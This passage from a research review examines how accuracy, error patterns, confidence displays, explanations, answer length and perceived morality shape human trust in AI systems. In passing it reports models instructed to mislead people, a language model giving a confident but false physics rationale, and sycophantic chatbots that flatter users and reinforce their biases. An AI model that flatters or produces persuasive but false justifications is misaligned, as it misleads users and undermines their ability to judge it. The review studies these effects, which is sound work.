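People resisted the slow assistant's errors better than the fast one's, even though the slow assistant was more accurate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if greater accuracy simply led people to follow a machine more. The delay possibly gave them time to form their own view, but speed and accuracy changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. People also had only 2.5 seconds to respond, and may sometimes have decided before the slow assistant's verdict arrived. Baker and colleagues inferred "blind compliance" with the fast assistant from people's decisions and did not ask people how much they trusted it.

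The researchers also combined individual responses into simulated teams of eight. When the assistant was wrong, these teams were 74% accurate with the fast assistant and 100% accurate with the slow one. The fast assistant tended to mislead many people on the same cases, so team members could not correct one another. However, the members never worked together, and a real team might have discussed the difficult cases.

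### Experienced players who choose their machines

In most of these experiments, participants had to work with the machine they were given. In the tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, nine teams of experienced quiz players chose AI teammates from a pool of agents with accuracies between about 30% and 80%. The 23 players knew the agents only by nickname and were not told how accurate they were. They learned about the agents by watching them play.

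The teams chose agents roughly in order of performance. The correlation between how highly teams ranked an agent and the points it earned on questions where players raced to answer was 0.81 in the in-person tournament and 0.60 in the online one. Each tournament had only eight agents, so the online correlation could have been due to chance.

On the race questions, an AI teammate could answer without asking the humans, and a wrong answer could cost points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could prevent this by muting the agent for the rest of the game. An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late.

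An agent's record mattered much less once players could see its answer. On other questions, the team gave its own answer first and then saw suggestions from two agents. When players revised their answers, they relied on agreement between the agents in 55% of cases, on their own knowledge in 35%, and on an agent's reputation in only 2%. This makes sense, because a record is most useful to someone who must hand over a task before seeing the result and so has less evidence to go on.

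The players also became better at choosing between agents that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. The tournament shows how skilled people use what they observe, but it does not establish that accuracy caused their choices, because agents were not randomly assigned to teams and a more accurate agent may also have written better explanations.

### Stakes, expertise and long use

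The randomised experiments give good evidence that learning of a machine's accuracy changes how often people follow it, but much less evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary work. Yin and colleagues used a bonus of 10 cents, which is a poor test of high stakes, and they note that the result might differ for doctors making life-or-death decisions. The pilots' mission was realistic, but it took place in a simulator, where no lives were at risk.

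The experiments were also too short to show what happens over months of use. The median participant in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment finished in about 17 minutes, and the students who talked to a language model had five conversations. Over months, people would see enough cases to judge a machine much more precisely, but they might also stop checking it or get used to its faults.

Most participants had little skill at the task. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, people working alone were right on 53.6% of the first 20 cases, barely better than chance. If people judge a machine by comparing it with themselves, such participants have unusually good reason to defer to it. Raees and Papangelis warn that crowd workers may not represent the people who would use a system professionally, and may put in little effort. The quiz players and pilots were experienced, but Scielzo and Lin do not report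 whether accuracy affected the pilots' trust differently from the novices'.

Some of the machines were also unrealistic. Jones and colleagues told their models to mislead people, and no company would knowingly sell an assistant that is always wrong. Raees and Papangelis caution that people may not treat such systems as they would real ones. Testing extreme accuracies makes an effect easier to detect, but it does not show whether users would notice the difference between, say, 85% and 90%.

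The lack of feedback in ordinary life may matter most. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask a language model about things they do not know, so they have trouble spotting its errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes besides bad advice. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer. In these cases, users must rely on a stated accuracy that may have been measured on different data, or on their own impression of how convincing the machine sounds.

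## How a machine's mistakes change trust

Researchers have given two accounts of how people respond when they learn that a machine has been wrong. In one, people stop using the machine, even when their alternative is worse. In the other, their trust rises and falls for a while, then settles at a level that reflects the machine's accuracy.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is named after people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm that forecasts better than a person does. The paper reports five studies with 2,367 participants. Some participants forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates, and others forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

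In four of the studies, the researchers randomly chose whether participants saw the results of the model, the human forecaster, both or neither over 10 or 15 practice forecasts. Participants then decided whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine a cash bonus. The human forecaster was usually the participant, but in one study it was an earlier participant.

The model did better in every study, yet people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. The table covers people who had seen both forecasters' results, and its last column converts the researchers' test statistics into correlations. A higher correlation means these people rejected the model more often than people who had not seen it perform.

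| Task | Human alternative | Model's average error | Human's average error | Correlation with rejecting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Oneself | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 0.38 |
| Business students | Another participant | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 0.23 |
| Airline passengers | Oneself | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | 0.12 |
| Airline passengers (repeat) | Oneself | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 0.15 |

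The effect was weakest where the model had the largest advantage, so people may have given its accuracy some weight, although the two tasks also differed in other ways. The last row reports a direct replication with 1,036 people, which the researchers ran because some similar earlier studies had found weaker results. The original airline study found no significant effect among people who had seen the model beat them (*p* = 0.11), but the replication found one.

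People were right to lose some confidence in the model. In the first study, its forecasts fell within 5 percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time. People who had seen no results guessed 47%, and those who had seen only the model's results still guessed 28%. People also overrated themselves: those who had seen only their own results guessed 27%, when the true figure for participants was about 14%. Their mistake was choosing the weaker forecaster, which cost them an average of 40 cents out of a possible $10.

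*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs. The students answered before seeing an automated aid's verdict. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers.

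In one of these experiments, only 23% of participants said they made their choice because they trusted the aid less than themselves. People can evidently refuse to use a machine for reasons other than distrust, so the 81% measures reliance rather than trust.

Students who saw the aid's verdict before answering seemed to rely on it too much. They were wrong on 27% of the photographs that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right. This pattern held whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. Some of the gap may come from photographs that were hard for both. Still, the same kind of task produced apparent over-reliance in this design and under-reliance in the other.

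### Trust that settles in order of accuracy

In *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy*, Yu, Taib and colleagues (2016) asked people to inspect drinking glasses on a simulated production line. A warning light showed whether a machine had classified each glass as faulty, and participants had no other information about the glass. After passing or rejecting it, they saw its true condition and rated their trust in the machine from 1 to 7. Each person inspected 30 glasses with each of four machines, which were 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. The researchers analysed the results of 21 people and rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1.

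By the last five glasses, average trust was 1 in the perfect machine and 0.33 in the least accurate one, and the other two fell between them in order of accuracy. The researchers conclude that users perceive a system's accuracy correctly and adjust their trust to match.

The ratings support only the conclusion that people ranked the machines correctly. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to that person's own range, so a score of 0.33 for a machine that was right seven times out of ten does not show whether people trusted it too little. Everyone also started with the perfect machine, which may have made the others look worse. *Do I Trust a Machine?*, a related chapter by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, reports notable differences between two groups of users, so the average may describe some people badly.

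Reliance changed much less than trust. Participants followed more than 90% of the advice from all four machines, and by the end only the 70% machine had significantly less influence than the perfect one. The researchers infer that people stop accepting a machine between 70% and 80% accuracy. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) mentions a similar threshold of 70% from earlier meta-analyses, but that is the point below which automation harms people's performance. It is also an average over very different studies, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

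### Why people reject some machines and keep others

People who ignored the warning light in the glass factory had to guess, and a machine that is right 70% of the time is better than guessing. Dietvorst's and Dzindolet's participants could use their own judgement instead, and many of them overrated it. Someone who expects to be right 80% of the time would consider the same machine less accurate than themselves.

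Some apparent aversion to machines may therefore be a preference for one's own judgment. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The participants made too little use of both. Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves. A study by He and Buijsman found that explaining a system's stated accuracy with analogies did not lead people to rely on it more appropriately when predicting loan outcomes. The researchers suspect that users overestimated their own ability.

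The form of the decision also matters. The glass inspectors could accept or reject each piece of advice, while Dietvorst's participants had to commit entirely to one forecaster. In the first study, people who had seen no results had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70 on a five-point scale). Among those who had seen both forecasters, confidence in the two was about equal (2.63 and 2.66). Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, so a modest loss of confidence in the model could reverse the choice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

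Length of use may also have contributed. Trust in the 80% and 90% machines took 20 to 25 glasses to settle, whereas Dietvorst's participants made a binding choice after 10 or 15 forecasts. They might have returned to the model if they had been able to use it for longer.

People often favour the machine before they see it make mistakes. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. Similarly, in Dietvorst's large airline study, people who had seen neither forecaster perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.75 and in themselves at 2.92. The same people may therefore show algorithm appreciation before they see a machine fail and algorithm aversion afterwards.

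### Why failures outweigh successes

In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues examined how trust changed from glass to glass, apparently using the same sessions as the 2016 paper. On the scale from 0 to 1, one failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by 0.203 and five by 0.205. Three failures in a row therefore lowered trust almost three times as much as five successes in a row raised it.

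The researchers also conclude that each further failure damages trust more than the last. Their averages only partly support this, since the second failure lowered trust by another 0.15, slightly less than the first. Runs of three failures were rare and probably came mostly from the least accurate machine, so the large drop after the third failure may partly reflect people's existing doubts about that machine.

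People can reasonably give a machine's failures more weight than its successes, because if they expect it to succeed, they learn little from each success. Suppose a user thinks a machine is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate. A 90% accurate machine is 1.5 times as likely as a 60% accurate one to give a right answer (0.9 ÷ 0.6), but the 60% accurate machine is four times as likely to give a wrong one (0.4 ÷ 0.1). The user would need to see between three and four successes to cancel out one failure.

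Trust can also fall further when expectations start high. In the large airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen only the model's results expected 15. The correct figure was 6. For their own forecasts, the corresponding expectations were 17 and 8, and the correct figure was about 2. Experience halved both expectations, so the drop was larger for the model, which people had expected to do better. Confidence ratings fell less evenly. Confidence in the model fell significantly, from 3.75 to 3.34, while people's confidence in themselves fell only from 2.92 to 2.78, which could be chance.

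A simple rule, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how trust can fall sharply after each error and still end up reflecting the machine's accuracy. Suppose a person's trust ranges from 0 to 1. After the machine succeeds, trust rises by 10% of the gap between its current level and 1. After the machine fails, trust falls by 30% of its current level.

After a success: *T* becomes *T* + 0.1(1 − *T*)

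After a failure: *T* becomes *T* − 0.3*T*

The table follows two machines that are each right eight times out of ten. Trust in both starts at 0.60.

| Outcome | Scattered errors | Trust | Clustered errors | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.64 | Right | 0.64 |
| 2 | Right | 0.68 | Right | 0.68 |
| 3 | Right | 0.71 | Right | 0.71 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.50 | Wrong | 0.50 |
| 5 | Right | 0.55 | Wrong | 0.35 |
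| 6 | Right | 0.59 | Right | 0.41 |
| 7 | Right | 0.63 | Right | 0.47 |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.44 | Right | 0.52 |
| 9 | Right | 0.50 | Right | 0.57 |
| 10 | Right | 0.55 | Right | 0.61 |

With scattered errors, trust ends lower than it began, although the machine was right 80% of the time. Over a long run, trust in a machine with accuracy *p* would average

0.1*p* ÷ (0.1*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)).

This comes to 0.75 for a machine that is 90% accurate, 0.57 at 80% and 0.44 at 70%. Under this rule, a failure always weighs more than a success, but people who keep using the machines still end up ranking them by accuracy.

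The two patterns lead to different results if people give up on a machine when their trust falls below some level. Someone whose limit is 0.40 would abandon the machine with clustered errors after the fifth outcome and never see it recover, but would keep the machine with scattered errors, because trust in it never falls below 0.44. An experimenter who recorded only the decision to quit would call this person averse to algorithms, while one who made everyone continue would see trust settle.

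The rule also leaves out that trust becomes steadier with use. Yu and colleagues found that a failure lowered trust less the longer people had worked with a machine. A cluster of errors should therefore lower trust more in the first week than a year later, though the study used only 30 glasses per machine, too few to show how trust changes over a year. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

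### Different errors at the same accuracy

Two systems that each check the same 1,000 concrete panels, 50 of them cracked, can both be 96% accurate but make different mistakes. The first might miss 40 cracks and raise no false alarms, while the second finds every crack but raises 40 false alarms. People who give recall more weight than precision, as Kay, Patel and Kientz's participants did when judging classifiers, would tend to prefer the second system.

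Trust during use may follow the opposite pattern. Dreslin and Baweja's *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda* cites an experiment by Johnson, Sanchez and colleagues (2004) in which false alarms reduced trust in a machine more than misses did. One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. A crew using the system that finds every crack would answer 90 alarms and discover that 40 were false. A crew using the other system would answer 10 alarms, all genuine. That crew would learn of the missed cracks only if someone checked the remaining panels, so it could trust its system more than the first crew does, even though its system is more dangerous.

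Mistakes on easy cases seem especially damaging to trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people who saw an aid fail on easy targets trusted it less on difficult ones too. These people may have reasoned that anything that misses an obvious target will surely miss a hidden one. This is sensible when judging a colleague, but the cases that are hard for a machine may not be the ones that are hard for people.

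People also judge an error partly by how absurd it looks. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, interviewed ten students and five engineers with training in machine learning after they had reviewed three image classifiers, which were 51%, 65% and 83% accurate. Several interviewees minded an error less if a person could imagine making it. Mistaking a cat for a dog was better than mistaking it for an aeroplane. One engineer said of finding a system's first error, "it destroyed my trust. And after that, I could not trust it".

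These are opinions from 15 interviews, and the researchers did not vary the plausibility of errors while holding accuracy constant. If the preference is general, it is risky because plausible errors are harder to notice. Dreslin and Baweja describe an experiment by Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) in which 175 people compared images with a machine's help. Participants generally accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, but also accepted wrong advice that looked convincing.

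In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) held the number of errors constant. They asked 130 people to check a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. Every screen showed 15 pictures, five of them wrongly labelled, and a yellow border marked each error as a low-confidence decision. Half the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, which the developers had trained the model to recognise, and the others saw errors on animals outside its training, such as squirrels.

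| Rating | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the model performs (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 3.38 | 0.127 |
| Whether it serves its purpose (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.85 | 0.728 |
| How clear its workings are (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 | 0.039 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 3.51 | 3.60 | 0.729 |

People found the model easier to understand when it failed on unfamiliar animals. Their comments suggest this was because they could explain those errors by its training, whereas those who saw it confuse cats with dogs had to guess at causes such as lighting or breed. But understanding the errors did not clearly improve people's opinion of the model's performance or make them more willing to rely on it.

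With four comparisons, one p-value could fall below 0.05 by chance, and the study was only large enough to reliably detect medium or large differences. It was also a weak test of whether the type of error matters, because the yellow borders warned participants about every mistake. Errors that a model makes with high confidence might affect trust differently.

### Human and machine teammates

Dreslin and Baweja, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, suggest three reasons why people often trust machine teammates less than human ones even when the machines are more accurate. People credit human teammates with goodwill and integrity, but can judge a machine only by its ability and predictability. People also blame machines more readily, either because they expect computers to be right or because blaming the machine relieves their own guilt. Finally, they have long practice at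 quickly forming working relationships with other people, but little with machines.

The evidence for these explanations is thin. Dreslin and Baweja drew on earlier literature and analysed three experimental papers and 46 comments that eight laboratory employees made about a language model's answers. The employees did not judge a human teammate, so their comments cannot show that they would have forgiven one. Of the three papers, only Dietvorst's offered people a human alternative. The review describes Dietvorst's participants as hearing advice from a human or machine teammate, but in four of the five studies the human forecaster was the participant, so these results concern trust in oneself as much as trust in colleagues.

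Dietvorst's participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, though they thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. Their view about learning gives a reason to treat human errors more leniently, because an old mistake is a weaker guide to the next forecast if the forecaster can learn. That view was fair for a fixed statistical formula, but it fits less well when developers regularly retrain a system.

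More recent evidence suggests that people may judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's and still prefer the machine's advice. When Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, a mixed record reduced GPT-5's influence far more than the humans'. GPT-5 still persuaded at least as many people as the humans did, perhaps partly because its messages were longer.

### What "accuracy drives trust" leaves out

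Accuracy predicts trust well in the glass factory, where people see every outcome, the errors are similar and the only alternative to using the machine is to guess. Elsewhere, accuracy alone doesn't predict trust as well, because trust depends on the errors people notice and falls more after an error than it rises after a success. How far it falls depends on what people expected, how easy the task seems to them and how absurd the mistake seems. Whether they then stop using the machine depends on how well they think they could do without it.

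On this view, raising a system's accuracy from 90% to 95% by removing errors that nobody had noticed should change trust very little. Removing a handful of absurd errors may increase trust considerably even if accuracy barely improves, although researchers have not yet compared the two approaches directly.

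## What changes trust when accuracy stays the same

People can trust two systems to different degrees even when both label the same pictures equally well. One system might flag doubtful labels, provide reasons that make sense to users, or sound more confident. Researchers study these effects by holding the machine's answers or its accuracy constant and changing what people see or read about it.

Almost any change that raises people's trust in a system brings that trust closer to a justified level if they underrate the system, but moves it further away if they already overrate it. The most useful changes raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, which may leave average trust the same.

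### Showing a classifier's confidence

Showing how confident the machine is in each answer is an obvious way to help people tell good answers from bad. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) asked 74 people to check the labels that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gave to 160 pictures. The screen showed only the label for some pictures and added the classifier's confidence for others, as a colour, a percentage or a bar chart of the five most likely labels. The researchers chose the pictures so that half the labels were wrong, and they cropped and blurred half the pictures to make the labels harder to judge.

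Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 44.7 with the plain display and between 45.3 and 47.5 with the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). Yet only 7% of participants liked the plain display best, and half preferred the bar chart. Trust depended on whether the label was right and whether people could see that it was.

| Picture and label | Average trust | Labels accepted |
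|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, right label | 72.1 | 86.9% |
| Unclear picture, right label | 51.3 | 60.2% |
| Unclear picture, wrong label | 36.1 | 31.3% |
| Clear picture, wrong label | 23.6 | 6.6% |

The researchers asked participants to rate their trust in the classifier over the whole experiment, but the ratings varied by almost 50 points depending on the label on the screen. The ratings therefore partly measure people's opinion of the latest answer.

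Higher trust might not have been an improvement. Participants also rated how accurately each label described its picture. These ratings averaged about 49 out of 100, and the classifier was right half the time, so participants hardly underrated it. A good confidence display should instead have widened the gap between trust in right labels and trust in wrong ones, but the displays did not do this, even on the blurred pictures, where people most needed help. Ingram and colleagues suspect that the classifier was too unreliable for any display to make a difference. Alternatively, its confidence may have been a bad guide to its errors.

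### Why class probabilities are a poor signal

An image classifier built from a neural network ends by computing a score for each possible label. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the scores, then

probability of label 1 = exp(*z*₁) ÷ [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …].

The classifier picks the label with the highest probability, and developers often report that probability as its confidence.

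Suppose a classifier scores a picture 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, and answers "cat" with a probability of 84%. If all the scores were twice as large, it would still answer "cat", but with a probability of 98%. Doubling the scores for every picture would therefore make the classifier look much more confident without correcting any errors. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 across the labels the classifier knows, so given a picture of a squirrel, it must divide the probability among cat, dog and horse, and it may give one of them a very high probability.

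In practice, classifiers assign high probabilities to some wrong answers and low probabilities to some right ones, as Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. Temperature scaling, a common remedy, divides all the scores by a single number chosen to make the probabilities more reliable overall. Because it uses the same number for every picture, it is not designed to identify the pictures that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Developers can get better estimates by training several classifiers and comparing their answers, or by running one classifier many times with random parts switched off, but both methods need more computing.

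Warmsley and colleagues trained a second network to assess the classifier. It receives the features the classifier extracts from a picture and learns from examples to output 1 when the classifier's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. On a sample of pictures, its outputs were mostly close to 1 for right labels and close to 0 for wrong ones, whereas the classifier's class probabilities for right and wrong labels overlapped heavily.

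### Trained self-assessment

To test whether this mattered to people, the researchers had each participant work with two versions of a classifier. Both were 80% accurate over 50 pictures, but one used class probabilities as its confidence and the other used the trained self-assessment. For each picture, the machine either asked for help or declined it, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label. The screen showed the machine's own label and confidence only after that decision, and the participant then rated their trust in the machine.

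In the first round, the machine asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold dropped by five points whenever the participant ignored a request and rose by five whenever they stepped in without one. In the second round, a neural network decided when to ask, using the machine's confidence and a prediction of the participant's trust. Each round had eight participants. Trust was about 34% higher with self-assessment in the first round and 52% higher in the second. The table gives the other results of the first round as averages per participant.

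| | Class probabilities | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels the person let through (of 10) | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Right labels the person needlessly took over (of 40) | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

With self-assessment, participants were clearly better at relying on the machine when it was right and stepping in when it was wrong. Based on these figures, they correctly decided whether to step in on 87% of pictures, compared with 72% without self-assessment.

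Whether the higher trust was deserved depends on what counts as performance. The labels were equally accurate, so judged by accuracy alone, both versions deserved the same trust. But one version gave better warnings of its errors, and a colleague who does that is more useful than an equally skilled one who doesn't. If the warnings count as part of competence, that version was more competent.

The size of the effect is uncertain. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, which also employs the researchers. The researchers have applied for a patent on the system. The screen also showed a running team score, which fell whenever a participant made the wrong decision about whether to step in. By the figures above, the score would have averaged about 87 with self-assessment and 72 without, so participants may have trusted the self-assessing version partly because they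 could see they were doing well with it.

Warmsley and colleagues think Ingram's displays failed to raise trust because they relied on class probabilities. That is plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways. Ingram's participants saw each label before deciding whether to keep it, and could often check it at a glance. HRL's participants had to decide before they saw the label, when a request for help was the only clue to its quality. The two HRL versions differed in when they asked for help as well as in the confidence they displayed, so the requests may explain most of the difference in trust. Rechkemmer and Yin found that uniformly higher confidence scores did not make people follow a model more, which is consistent with this explanation because such scores do not single out the doubtful cases.

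The order in which a machine does its tasks can also increase trust in it. Warmsley and colleagues describe a table-clearing robot, built by Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), that learned to move low-risk objects such as plastic bottles while its partner's trust was low, and high-risk ones such as wine glasses once trust was high. This can work without any change in the robot's skill. The resulting trust is deserved if the robot handles wine glasses as well as plastic bottles, but success with the bottles is weak evidence of that.

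### Explanations that make sense to people

Explanations might help people judge a machine by showing how it reached an answer. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, with labels that were right either 95% or 70% of the time. One group saw only the labels. Another also saw red boxes around the features that had supposedly led to each label, such as ears and snouts. A third saw boxes around the background or plain patches of fur. The students then predicted whether the system would be right about each of 50 new pictures and estimated its overall accuracy.

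Students who saw the badly placed boxes expected more errors than those who saw no boxes, whether the system had been 95% or 70% accurate. Students who saw well-placed boxes did not expect fewer errors than those who saw none. In this experiment, then, poor explanations reduced trust, but good ones did not noticeably increase it. With about ten students for each combination of accuracy and explanation, the researchers could have missed a modest gain.

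Nourani and colleagues treat the lower expectations as a mistake, because the students had seen the system do better. They are right if the new pictures are of the same kind. But a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may fail when the dog is on a sofa, so a user who learns about the grass has good reason to expect trouble with new pictures. The experiment cannot show which reaction was correct, because the researchers made up the labels and drew the boxes by hand, and there was no classifier to test on new pictures.

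This also means that none of the boxes showed how a real system worked. The students responded to how sensible the explanations looked and had no way to check whether they were true. Nourani and colleagues distinguish explanations that make sense to people from faithful ones, which reflect what the model used. A box around the grass may be faithful but look absurd, while a box around the dog's ears may look sensible even though the classifier ignored them. The box around the ears would then hide a fact that should lower trust.

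The amount of detail in an explanation also matters. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec (2016) in which people lost trust when an explanation gave too little detail or too much. In another, by Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), people who received no explanations lost trust in a system over time, while those who received them tended to trust it more at the start. *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems* (2023), Ingram's doctoral thesis, reports that people felt they understood a classifier better when they saw a heat map of the image regions behind its label. That feeling does not necessarily mean they could judge the classifier well, and the thesis describes its overall results as inconclusive.

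### Reasons written to order

Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had models choose an answer first and then explain it in response to a separate prompt, so the explanation played no part in producing the answer.

One question was what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose the right answer, velocity. When the researchers told it to sound sure and be brief, it explained that velocity is conserved in collisions. This is false; collisions conserve total momentum. When they told it to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they were stuck together. A reader who knows no physics could find either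 explanation convincing, and neither is a good reason to accept or doubt the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues compared how well people and models could spot the models' wrong answers. People read a model's ordinary explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers or, for short-answer questions, to the statement that its answer was true. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen right answer would get higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50.

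| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were far from perfect, but they contained much more information about errors than people got from the explanations. Raw probabilities therefore have some value, even if a classifier can do better with trained self-assessment.

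People also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only about 55% of its questions right and PaLM2 about 50%. Participants could not have known that the questions were unusually hard for the models. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

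### Length and tone

In another experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident their wording was. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, about nine words long, contained only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score on the measure in the table was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra length therefore increased trust in both right and wrong answers. People already tended to overrate the models, and longer explanations generally made them do so more.

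The wording of explanations strongly affected people's confidence in the model's answers. People gave lower estimates of its accuracy when the explanation began by saying that the model was "not sure", and higher ones when it was "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers then kept only the estimates from cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better than people who had read the ordinary explanations.

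This was a simulation, since no participant worked with a model whose wording always matched its confidence. With practice, people might learn to use such wording better, or they might stop noticing it. On the multiple-choice questions, matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. They usually knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

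Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but do not test, two reasons why models might write overconfident explanations. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Also, once a model has given an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. But people may well still be tempted to trust long answers, which could partly explain why GPT-5, whose messages were much longer, was more persuasive than human advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

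### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with their opinions. A 2025 preprint by Rathje and colleagues, cited by Everett and colleagues, suggests that sycophantic AI tools strengthen people's existing biases and that people see these tools as more intelligent and more moral. People also tend to phrase their searches in ways that favour what they already believe, so even a chatbot that doesn't flatter may often seem to agree with them.

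Users can easily mistake agreement for accuracy. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time. The user never learns the correct answers, so they judge each machine by how often it agrees with them. In the table, an "independent" machine makes errors that are unrelated to the user's.

| Machine | Actual accuracy | Share of answers that match the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the user | 60% | 100% |
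| Independent | 60% | 52% |
| Independent and much better | 90% | 58% |

A machine that always agrees with the user looks perfect to them, although it is only as accurate as they are. The best machine appears to be wrong 42% of the time, because it disagrees with the user whenever exactly one of them is mistaken. Users who get feedback on the correct answers would soon notice the first machine's errors.

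Among changes that leave accuracy the same, a machine's agreement with its user most clearly moves trust away from the level the machine deserves. A machine that always agrees is wrong whenever the user is wrong, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable.

### Perceived morality

People may also distrust a machine that works well because they think it is unethical. Everett and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons with good sensors could be more efficient than soldiers. Yet people strongly disapprove of using these weapons in military strikes, largely because they see them as less moral.

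How much morality matters to trust seems to depend on the system's job. In a 2026 preprint by Claessens and Everett, people's ratings of both performance and morality correlated with their overall trust in each of 20 AI systems. Performance was the stronger indicator for some, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality was stronger for others, such as autonomous killer drones. In a related finding, Kaplan and colleagues' meta-analysis showed that performance predicted trust in plain algorithms and automated vehicles better than it predicted trust in social robots and chatbots.

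This makes sense if people base their trust on what could go wrong. A map usually fails by choosing a bad route, whereas a drone strike can hit its exact target and still be an atrocity. But the study of 20 systems compared ratings with other ratings, so it cannot show that a change in perceived morality would change trust.

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In two of its pilot studies, with 362 and 332 participants, people rated an AI similar to current models and then read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. The moral breakthrough made the AI seem more trustworthy, even though it was not described as more intelligent. However, participants only read about these systems. Real users have no reliable announcement that a machine has become more moral, so they have to infer its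 morality from what it says and does.

These inferences can be self-serving. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people put more trust in self-driving cars that protect their passengers than in those that protect pedestrians. They also cite research in which people were less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gained from it. Such trust may fit Lee and See's definition, since the machine helps achieve the user's goals, but a pedestrian would have good reason not to share it.

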